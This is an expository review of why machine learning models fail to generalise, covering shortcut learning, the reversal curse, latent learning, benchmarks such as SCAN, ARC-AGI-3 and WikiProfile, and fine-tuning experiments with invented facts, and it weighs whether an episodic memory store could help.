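# Why machine learning systems fail to generalise, and whether episodic memory can help

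## What it means to generalise, and where a network keeps what it learns

In machine learning, to generalise is to perform correctly on cases that were not in the training data. A program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is useful only if it works on new photographs. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the classical theory assumes the new cases and the training cases are independent draws from the same source. Under that assumption, mathematicians can show when a model that has learned from a random sample should make few errors on further draws. Without it, there are no guarantees in the general case. Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model is trained on and the kind it is used on.

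Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also fail in a way that is harder to predict. A model can see a fact in training, reproduce it on request, and still wrongly answer a question that the fact settles. Some researchers think this happens because networks largely lack an ability that animals and people have, and they propose a memory for particular experiences as part of the remedy. Whether they are right depends a good deal on where a network keeps what it learns, which can be in its weights or in its input.

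### Weights and context

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple processing units. Every connection between units carries a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, learning algorithms adjust the connections when the model makes mistakes. The usual method is gradient descent. The algorithm runs an example through the network and sums up the error in a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for each weight *w*, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

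*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The network learns only by repeating these small corrections over a very large number of examples. Researchers call this parametric learning because the weights are the network's parameters.

For a language model the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "Plato taught" the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is small if the model expected "Aristotle" and large if it did not. Over a whole text the losses add up:

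*L* = − Σ log *p*(token *i* | tokens 1 to *i* − 1)

Models of this kind, called autoregressive models, learn to predict each token using only the tokens before it.

Developers do most of this work in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It changes the weights by the same rule, so it is also parametric learning. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

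Only the input changes from one use to the next. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company's page on a model it released in September 2026, gives a window of 1 million tokens, enough for several novels. Most current models also have an attention mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter for the token being predicted. A user can therefore supply the rules of an invented code and ask for a message in it, and the model can often write one without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the model retains nothing from it once the text has left the window.

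Many recent models write intermediate text before giving a final answer. This test-time reasoning uses the same window, because each sentence the model writes becomes input for the next.

### Three kinds of failure

A model may get a new question wrong because it learned a rule that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They gave each type of fact (the country a place is in, the genre of a work) its own grammatical pattern and fine-tuned a family of open models, OLMo 2, on the resulting sentences. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% when the same facts were put into a pattern that belonged to another type. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their antonyms, which destroyed the meaning,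 accuracy was still 93%. The model had tied its answers to the grammatical pattern of the sentence. In another example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?". That example is extreme, since the fine-tuned models were right at most 24% of the time when the familiar pattern was filled with random words.

Another possibility is that the model never stored the information. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and asking them to supply the fact, either by completing the passage or by answering a question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it more than half the time in either format. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion weights, had failed to encode 85% of the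 2,150 facts, and the version with 27 billion had failed to encode 23%. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had failed to encode between 2% and 5%.

The remaining case is information that the model has stored but cannot use for a new kind of question. Calderon and colleagues also asked about each fact without the surrounding passage, twice in the order of the original text and twice in reverse. Without test-time reasoning, the models that had encoded 95–98% of the facts failed to recall 26–34% of them. With test-time reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but counted as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The comparison between the two directions avoids that problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded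 when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed it. Test-time reasoning cut the difference from about 9 points to 2.

There is similar evidence for single words. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) counted a word as a failure if a model never produced it from its definition in 21 attempts. The models could still pick most of these words from four options. Among words with a clear result, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and by 4.9 to 1 in a harder Chinese set. Recognition is easier than production, and a model may sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others. The ratios are therefore good evidence that the weights store something about these words, but weaker evidence that they store the words in full.

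The remedy depends on the cause. More data, a larger model or a document to consult can help when the network never stored the facts, and training examples that break the misleading pattern can help when it learned a wrong rule. The case for episodic memory mainly concerns information that the network has stored but cannot access.

### Plato and Aristotle

The best-known example of stored information that a model fails to retrieve is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that give B and ask for A. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's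 son. Berglund and colleagues called the GPT-4 result tentative because they did not know what was in the model's training data.

The shorthand "A is B" can mislead, since "Plato taught Aristotle" does not imply that Aristotle taught Plato. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse more carefully. A model is trained on a fact in which A stands in some relation *R* to B, and is then asked for A using the inverse relation, *R*⁻¹. The inverse of "taught" is "was a pupil of", so here the question would be whose pupil Aristotle was. A model suffers from the curse only if it fails a question that the original fact answers.

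Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, a paper from Google DeepMind that later sections take up in detail, use the same two philosophers to separate four cases. Suppose a model has trained on documents that state "Plato taught Aristotle" and go on to ask whom Plato taught. The researchers then put a question to it forwards or backwards, with the sentence in the input or without it. They predict these results:

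| Question | Sentence in the input | Sentence absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did Plato teach?" | Correct | Correct |
| "Who taught Aristotle?" | Correct | Incorrect |

The three successes show that the model has every piece it needs to answer the backward question. It answers the forward question with nothing to consult, so the fact must be in its weights in some form. It must also be able to reverse the relation, since it answers the backward question when the sentence is in front of it. Lampinen and colleagues still expect it to fail when it has to combine these pieces from its weights alone.

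They also state the claim more generally. Let *x* be a text, *t* a task that accompanies it and *f*(*x*, *t*) the correct response, so that the model trains on the sequence [*x*, *t*, *f*(*x*, *t*)]. Let *t*′ be a different task that the same text would support and that the model has learned to do from other examples. They claim that training on the sequence with *t* will not in general prepare the model for *t*′ once *x* is no longer in its input. Because the answer to *t*′ was latent in the text, they use the term latent learning, borrowed from experiments on rats in mazes, for learning something of no use to the present task in a form that can serve a later one. Reversals are one instance. Others are answering in a second language, combining facts from separate documents, and finding the way to an object that the learner has often passed but never had to reach.

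The form of the loss may explain this. When a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle", the loss falls if the model gives "Aristotle" a higher probability after "Plato taught", but no term in the loss concerns the probability of "Plato" after "Aristotle". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models became accurate on reversals only when training required them to predict the missing name itself. Even then, the network seemed to store the two directions separately. The distinction between missing and unusable information is therefore less clear than it first appeared, because the backward fact may never have been stored. Calderon and colleagues disagree, citing evidence that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from a list. The dispute matters more for theories of what a network has learned than for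 the proposed remedy, because a model with the original sentence in its input can answer in either case.

The prediction holds in general but has exceptions. A model trained on text saying that eagles have wings may answer that eagles are birds without reversing anything. A statistical link that lets a model reach the answer without making the inference under test is called an associative cue. The philosophers example has another problem. Any large model has been trained on many texts about Plato and Aristotle, with the facts stated in both directions, and will answer all four questions. The example shows the logic of the test, but an actual test needs facts that cannot have appeared in the model's training data.

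### A memory for particular experiences

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of long-term memory. *A short natural history of mental time travels* uses the standard definitions, in which episodic memory holds personal experiences together with their time and place, and semantic memory holds general knowledge of the world, detached from any occasion of learning it. *Context Size and Set Size Effects* gives the example of the German word for "dog". Knowing that the word is "Hund" is semantic memory, while remembering the moment of learning it is episodic. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and according to *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, the psychologist Endel Tulving, who drew the distinction, offered it only as a "pretheoretical" first step.

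A network's weights are closer to semantic memory, since they blend the effects of many examples and keep few of them whole. Lampinen and colleagues propose adding a counterpart to episodic memory, a store of past texts or episodes in their original form. For each new question, the system finds a relevant episode and puts it back into the input, where the model can use it more flexibly than anything in its weights. In the Plato example, the model can already answer the backward question when the sentence is in its input, and retrieval puts it there. The design follows complementary learning systems theory, according to which the brain pairs fast storage of episodes in the hippocampus with slow learning of regularities in the neocortex.

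Language models are already commonly given documents to consult, a practice called retrieval, and Lampinen and colleagues grant that at some level their point restates the fact that retrieval helps. Their narrower claim about latent learning is that a model can answer correctly even when the store holds the fact in the wrong form for the question. By contrast, if the model is asked who taught Aristotle and the retrieved page states that Aristotle's teacher was Plato, a correct answer shows only that the model can read. If retrieval works across such differences in form, developers would also not have to guess during training which questions people will later ask.

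### What each kind of study can establish

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, can show that a failure occurs and how often, but it is much less good at showing why. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to measure, while 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. It also notes that a model's reasoning can be hard to separate from what the model already knows, which is the separation at issue here. Comparing one published model with another does not settle the cause either. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models differ from older ones in both design and training data, and that developers increasingly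 tune the data to resemble the benchmarks. A better score could therefore come from the design or from the data.

Researchers can isolate the effect of one change by training copies of a model that differ only in that respect and measuring the average difference in the outcome. They make up facts so that the model can only have learned them from the experiment. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". This control makes the experiments less realistic, since a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and fine-tuning is an imperfect stand-in for pre-training. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning experiments go over the same texts several times and so overstate how readily a model would leak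 a text it saw only once.

Mathematical analysis can prove that a network must fail in a particular way if certain assumptions about the network and its training hold, but whether any working model meets those assumptions is a separate question. Inspecting a network's internal activity can provide evidence about whether that particular network does. Studies of animals and people can show that damage to a particular part of the brain removes a particular ability. Such findings are evidence about how brains generalise and a reason to try a similar design in machines, but they don't show that machines need it.

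The most direct test is to give a network a memory and see whether it answers questions it failed before. In the most controlled version, oracle retrieval, researchers guarantee that the network receives at least one relevant episode. Success shows that the network can use the right memory, but not that it could have found it. Agents working on real tasks have to find the memory and use it. Their results are the closest to practice but the hardest to interpret, because an agent with a memory usually also differs from one without it in its instructions, tools and input length.

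## Benchmark tests of trained models on unfamiliar inputs and questions

Researchers usually test a model by splitting one collection of examples at random, training on one part and testing on the other. A model that has learned a wrong rule can easily pass this test. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, a network that detects grass will find the cows in both parts and score about as well as one that has learned what a cow is. Some benchmarks therefore use test data that deliberately differs from the training data.

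### Rules that hold only in the training data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word shortcut for a rule that works on a random test split but fails on systematically different data. In a simple example from the paper, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. It did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have distinguished stars from moons in the training images.

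One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Other networks relied on surface texture and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that bigger datasets would fix the problem, since they have systematic biases too.

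Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) used *WILDS*, ten datasets whose training and test data come from different real sources, to measure how much performance drops. In one dataset, a network learns to spot tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. In the baseline experiments, accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from the other hospital. In another dataset, networks identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Their score, which weights rare species as heavily as common ones, fell from 47 to 31 when the photographs came from cameras not used in training.

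Models can score lower even on a careful copy of a test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) repeated the procedure used to create ImageNet, for years the standard collection of labelled photographs, to build a new test set. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) attributed most of an 11.7-point drop to an artefact of noise in the selection of the new images, which left about 3.6 points unexplained.

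The models that did best on the old ImageNet test also did best on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across many other shifts. After a suitable rescaling, models' accuracy on the shifted data rose almost linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. The pattern was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the tumour slides. Where it holds, a better score on the ordinary test predicts a better score after the shift, but the gap between the two scores remains.

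Some later models did better on unfamiliar inputs than their scores on the standard test predicted. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared an ordinary ImageNet network with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, the ordinary network scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. The web is full of sketches, which CLIP may have seen in training, so it isn't clear that it generalises better in any deep sense. Fang and colleagues (2022) later traced most of its robustness to the variety of its training images, which suggests that the test images differed much less from CLIP's training data than from ImageNet.

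A learner can also acquire a skill but use it for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents by rewarding them for reaching a coin in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of those levels made the error much rarer.

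### Familiar parts in new combinations

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) tested for a different failure using SCAN, a benchmark of about 20,000 commands in a toy language. The correct answer to each command is a sequence of actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When the commands were split randomly into training and test sets, networks got 99.8% of the test commands right. In a harder split, the training data included "jump" only on its own but used other verbs in every kind of phrase. On test commands such as "jump twice", the best network got only 1.2% right. On commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best accuracy was about 21%.

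The "jump" split resembles the Plato example from the previous section. The network can carry out "jump" and can carry out "twice" with other verbs, but it can't combine the two from its weights.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a remedy in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated word meanings. Because the meanings changed with each task, storing them in the weights was useless. The network had to work them out from a few examples in its input, so it learned in its weights how to combine examples. Its error rate on the SCAN tests with a new word fell below 1%, but it still failed every time on the test with longer sequences.

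Language models later solved that test as well. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2022) gave a model from OpenAI 14 worked examples and had it break each long command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99% of the commands right, compared with 16% when it reasoned step by step without first splitting the command. Both remedies put examples in the input, where a retrieved memory would also go, and both needed a model that could use examples given that way.

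### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Tests like SCAN have long been too easy for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions intended to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the task. A model with the right general rule should answer all four correctly.

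Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, single-try accuracy is *c*/6. The stricter measure is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right:

*C*(*c*, 4) / *C*(6, 4)

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. One slip in six lowers a question's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Kelly and colleagues multiplied this quantity across the four questions of a family to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right.

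The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the 16-answer measure. The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on that measure, and the weakest scored 18.6%. Small differences between models grow on the 16-answer measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

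Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because nearly all of them solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is generous, since one right answer in 16 is enough. The scores for individual questions are less encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.9% when allowed four, so it missed the same few questions almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on families came from questions that a model never got right in six attempts, and the other half came from inconsistency.

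Failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family of four variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three wrong only 11 times in total. A missing general skill should have hurt performance on all four, so something particular to that variant's picture or wording must have misled models from several companies.

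Another model, acting as a judge, classed 73% of the wrong answers as failures of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In 8% of wrong answers, the tested model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or by accepting a false premise. This was the category closest to a shortcut. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

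The exam exaggerates the weakness in one respect, because its makers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the questions weren't chosen because those models failed them. The title also suggests a closer comparison with people than was made. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody gave them the variants or asked them the same question more than once. The results therefore don't show whether people are more consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra.

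### ARC-AGI and the value of keeping notes

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that a solver should not have seen before. In the first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03%. The entry trained on large amounts of artificial data and adjusted its weights during the test. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%. Frontier models, which don't have to run on the competition's limited hardware, score higher. *Results*, the leaderboard run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

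ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games. Chollet (2026), who created the series, reported when introducing it that people could solve every game while frontier systems scored below 1%. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The first failure it listed, "True Local Effect, False World Model", resembles the mistake of an agent that learns to run right but never learns about the coin.

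By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the rise in scores came from better models, and the rest came from letting them keep their earlier reasoning. In the standard set-up, the software that connects a model to the game (the harness) deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old history instead of deleting it, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced only one sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

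Other models improved in the same way:

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning carried forward | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest account. In the standard set-up, the model chose which notes to carry forward, and its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore raised this model's score more than reasoning longer about each move. It also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't relying on brute force. ARC Prize cautions that the games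 are closed and predictable, and that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

These results support a fairly limited kind of memory, in which the model keeps a record of the game it is playing. This is closer to a person's working notes than to recalling a different game from last month. Nobody outside the companies can see what the preserved reasoning contains, but designs with a visible record also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard for agents that wrote confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs into files, with no training on the test games. Frieder credits a combination of design choices, including the files. Faisal reports that the competition's first prize for a paper went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, who gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and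 done and let it search that history with code. This is closer to an episodic store, but it still covers only a single game.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

The benchmarks so far test new inputs, whereas WikiProfile, built by Calderon and colleagues, tests old information under new questions. Its main results appear in the previous section. The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had a language model extract facts, write questions and use web search to discard any question with more than one good answer. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each. They put each question to 13 models eight times, with and without test-time reasoning, and collected more than 4 million graded answers.

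Two of the ten questions come with the truncated passage and test encoding. Four come without it and test recall. Two of these are direct, following the order of the text, and two are reversed. The last four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice. In one of the paper's examples, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail the reversed question, which asks which famous band played its first gig there.

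Calderon and colleagues compared models' knowledge of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages with their knowledge of facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Wording made no detectable difference to recall in any of 104 comparisons, but the direction of the question did. In the larger models, 40–50% of recall failures involved only the reverse questions.

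Multiple choice removed this disadvantage. With four options to pick from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model that had stored the fact in one direction only could also pass this test. If the options include Oasis, the model can start from that name and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. The result shows that the weights hold the information in a usable form, but it doesn't show that they hold a backward link.

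### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, test-time reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was poorest. It added 20.1 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts and 11.3 to its recall of popular ones.

This is surprising, because the questions involve a single fact and need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts. Or it might bring up related material that helps the model find what it has stored, much as someone trying to remember a name thinks about where they last heard it.

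They could test the first explanation. If variety were the cause, a model would more often give at least one right answer in several attempts, but it would not become reliably right. Models trained to reason did become more reliable, so variety cannot be the main cause of their gain. Reliability fell in the open Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, so variety may explain much of their gain.

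The evidence is less decisive between the other two explanations. Calderon and colleagues favour the third because reasoning helps mostly with encoded facts. But a model could answer a reverse question by listing candidate bands and testing each one in the forward direction, as it might with multiple choice. This would combine recall of the stored forward link with a small inference. It fits the finding that reasoning nearly closed the gap between forward and reverse questions in GPT-5.

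The frontier models could recall 10–20% of all the facts only with reasoning. Reasoning takes extra computation, and a model has to detect when it is needed.

### Unknown training data and invisible storage

All these comparisons depend on what the models saw in training, which outsiders seldom know. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports OpenAI's statement that the training data for o3-preview, an early version of one of its reasoning models, included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The model's score still has some value, but it no longer measures performance on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Kelly and colleagues guard against this problem by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private.

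WikiProfile has the opposite difficulty because it needs facts that *were* in the models' training data. It uses Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it, but it cannot establish how often a fact appeared elsewhere, or in which order. When GPT-5 answers a reverse question, it may have reversed the fact, or its training data may have included a sentence that already put the fact that way round. The 74% of encoded facts that it recalled in reverse could therefore overstate its ability to reverse facts. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in a model's training data.

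Encoding is also inferred from behaviour. A capable model may sometimes guess a fact from hints in the passage leading up to it, although Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that looked guessable. A model may also have stored a fact that neither of the two prompts elicited. Because the encoding questions have the same answers as the direct questions, analysing only encoded facts could favour the direct questions, but the main results held when the researchers included every fact. Still, "encoded" in this benchmark means only that the original passage elicits the fact. Determining how the network stores it requires experiments that control the training data or examine the network's internals.

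### Which failures a memory of past examples could address

A store of training examples contains the same coincidences as the training data. If every stored star sits at the top right or bottom left, retrieving a hundred of them will not help a network learn to use shape instead of position. Similarly, if every stored level has the coin on the right, retrieving those levels will not help an agent learn to go to the coin instead of running right. Memory could help if the store held exceptions, such as a few levels with the coin elsewhere or one cow on a beach, and the system retrieved them when they were relevant. But the CoinRun agents learned from a small share of exceptions through ordinary training, so it isn't clear that such cases need a memory.

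Memory is poorly suited to fixing most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture has misread that picture, and retrieving pictures of other mugs is unlikely to help much. Retrieval could even do harm on the altered riddles, because the closest match in the store would often be the original riddle, whose answer is wrong for the altered version. Seeing both versions might help a model detect the difference, but a model that missed it would be more likely to give the original answer.

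SCAN is a better candidate for episodic memory. The network that fails on "jump twice" has trained on "jump" and on "walk twice", so a store of its training examples would contain both pieces. Lake and Baroni (2023) showed that a suitably trained network can combine such pieces when they are in its input. Their network still failed on longer sequences, and the solution there was to break the command into parts.

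Of these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly that a model can need to remember its own past. It provides the least evidence about whether memories from one task help with another, because a record of one game could help with another only if the games had something in common, and their designers tried to make each one new.

The facts in WikiProfile that models encode but fail to recall are the best fit for episodic memory. The test for encoding already works a little like such a memory, because it puts most of the original passage back into the input, and the model can often then supply the fact. A real memory store would return the whole passage, including the answer, even for facts the model never encoded, so a higher overall score would not show that memory had repaired recall. A more informative comparison would use only the encoded facts, store each passage in its original order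 and ask the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues tested their models without external tools, so they did not run this comparison. Reasoning also leaves less for memory to improve. The best models still failed on 11–12% of the facts after reasoning, so a memory would be useful mainly for those, or for answering the others with less computation.

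## Fine-tuning experiments with invented facts

Unlike the Wikipedia facts in WikiProfile, an invented fact cannot already have appeared in a model's training data in the reverse order. Researchers invented Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so they controlled the word order of every sentence about her that the model saw. Researchers can also check for leaks by testing the model before fine-tuning, when it should do no better than guessing.

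In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tune an existing model on invented facts, confirm that it can repeat them, and then ask it questions whose answers follow from those facts but are not stated directly in any training document.

### The reversal curse experiment

Berglund and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023, using models now several generations old. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities and divided them into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as with Daphne Barrington. In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The training set had 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order used, making 3,600 short documents in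 total.

The largest version of GPT-3 gave these results on the two groups that it saw in one order only:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, since training might make the right name more likely without making it the most likely. For the celebrities whose names came first, Berglund and colleagues therefore compared

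log *p*(correct name | description) with log *p*(random name | description)

If training strengthens the backward link at all, it should make the correct name more likely on average. The researchers ran the comparison 12 times, three times at each of four model sizes, and statistical tests showed no difference. A training set of 40,000 documents did not help, and neither did switching to Llama 1, a family of models from Meta. The failure also appeared with instructions instead of celebrities. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80% of the time. When the answer came before the question in the instruction, they followed it less than 7% of the time.

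### A bias towards practised answers

In a May 2025 study, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash but scored it differently. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct name and three other celebrities' names, and counted the answer as right if the correct name was the most probable. A model that had learned nothing would score about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, so a failure to learn the facts can't alone explain the result.

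The cause was a bias towards celebrity names that had followed a description in training, because the model had learned to give those names as answers. It favoured them whatever the question was. The names under test had only come before a description. A score near zero therefore reflects this bias as well as any missing backward link, so a weak link could still exist. The same bias may have affected the comparison of probabilities in the original experiment, which took its random names from the fine-tuning data. In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was on average slightly more likely than the correct one.

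Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried to remove the problem by fine-tuning a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 120 celebrities and adding examples that asked for a random name from the list, with no description. This gave the model practice at producing names that had never followed a description. They then let it answer freely instead of scoring a fixed set of names. It still failed the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts.

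This rules out the simplest objection, that the model had never learned to produce the names. It doesn't fully remove the bias, because only half the names had followed descriptions in training. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal works only when training makes the model predict the missing name. Predicting the name without context was not enough here, so the model probably has to predict it from the description.

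### The same data in the weights or in the input

In their May 2025 study, Lampinen and colleagues mainly aimed to compare two ways of giving a model the same information. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or placed the dataset in its input, then asked the same questions. They scored every test by comparing the likelihoods of possible answers, without listing those answers for the model.

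| Test | Material | Input compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | 3,600 short documents | Almost perfect, against almost zero |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | Much better |
| Reversed comparisons | 100 comparisons of nonsense things | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Reversals and syllogisms in a hierarchy | 2,200 invented articles | Moderately better |
| Rephrased facts in the hierarchy | The same articles | Slightly better |
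| Held-out categories in the hierarchy | The same articles | Barely better, and both poor |

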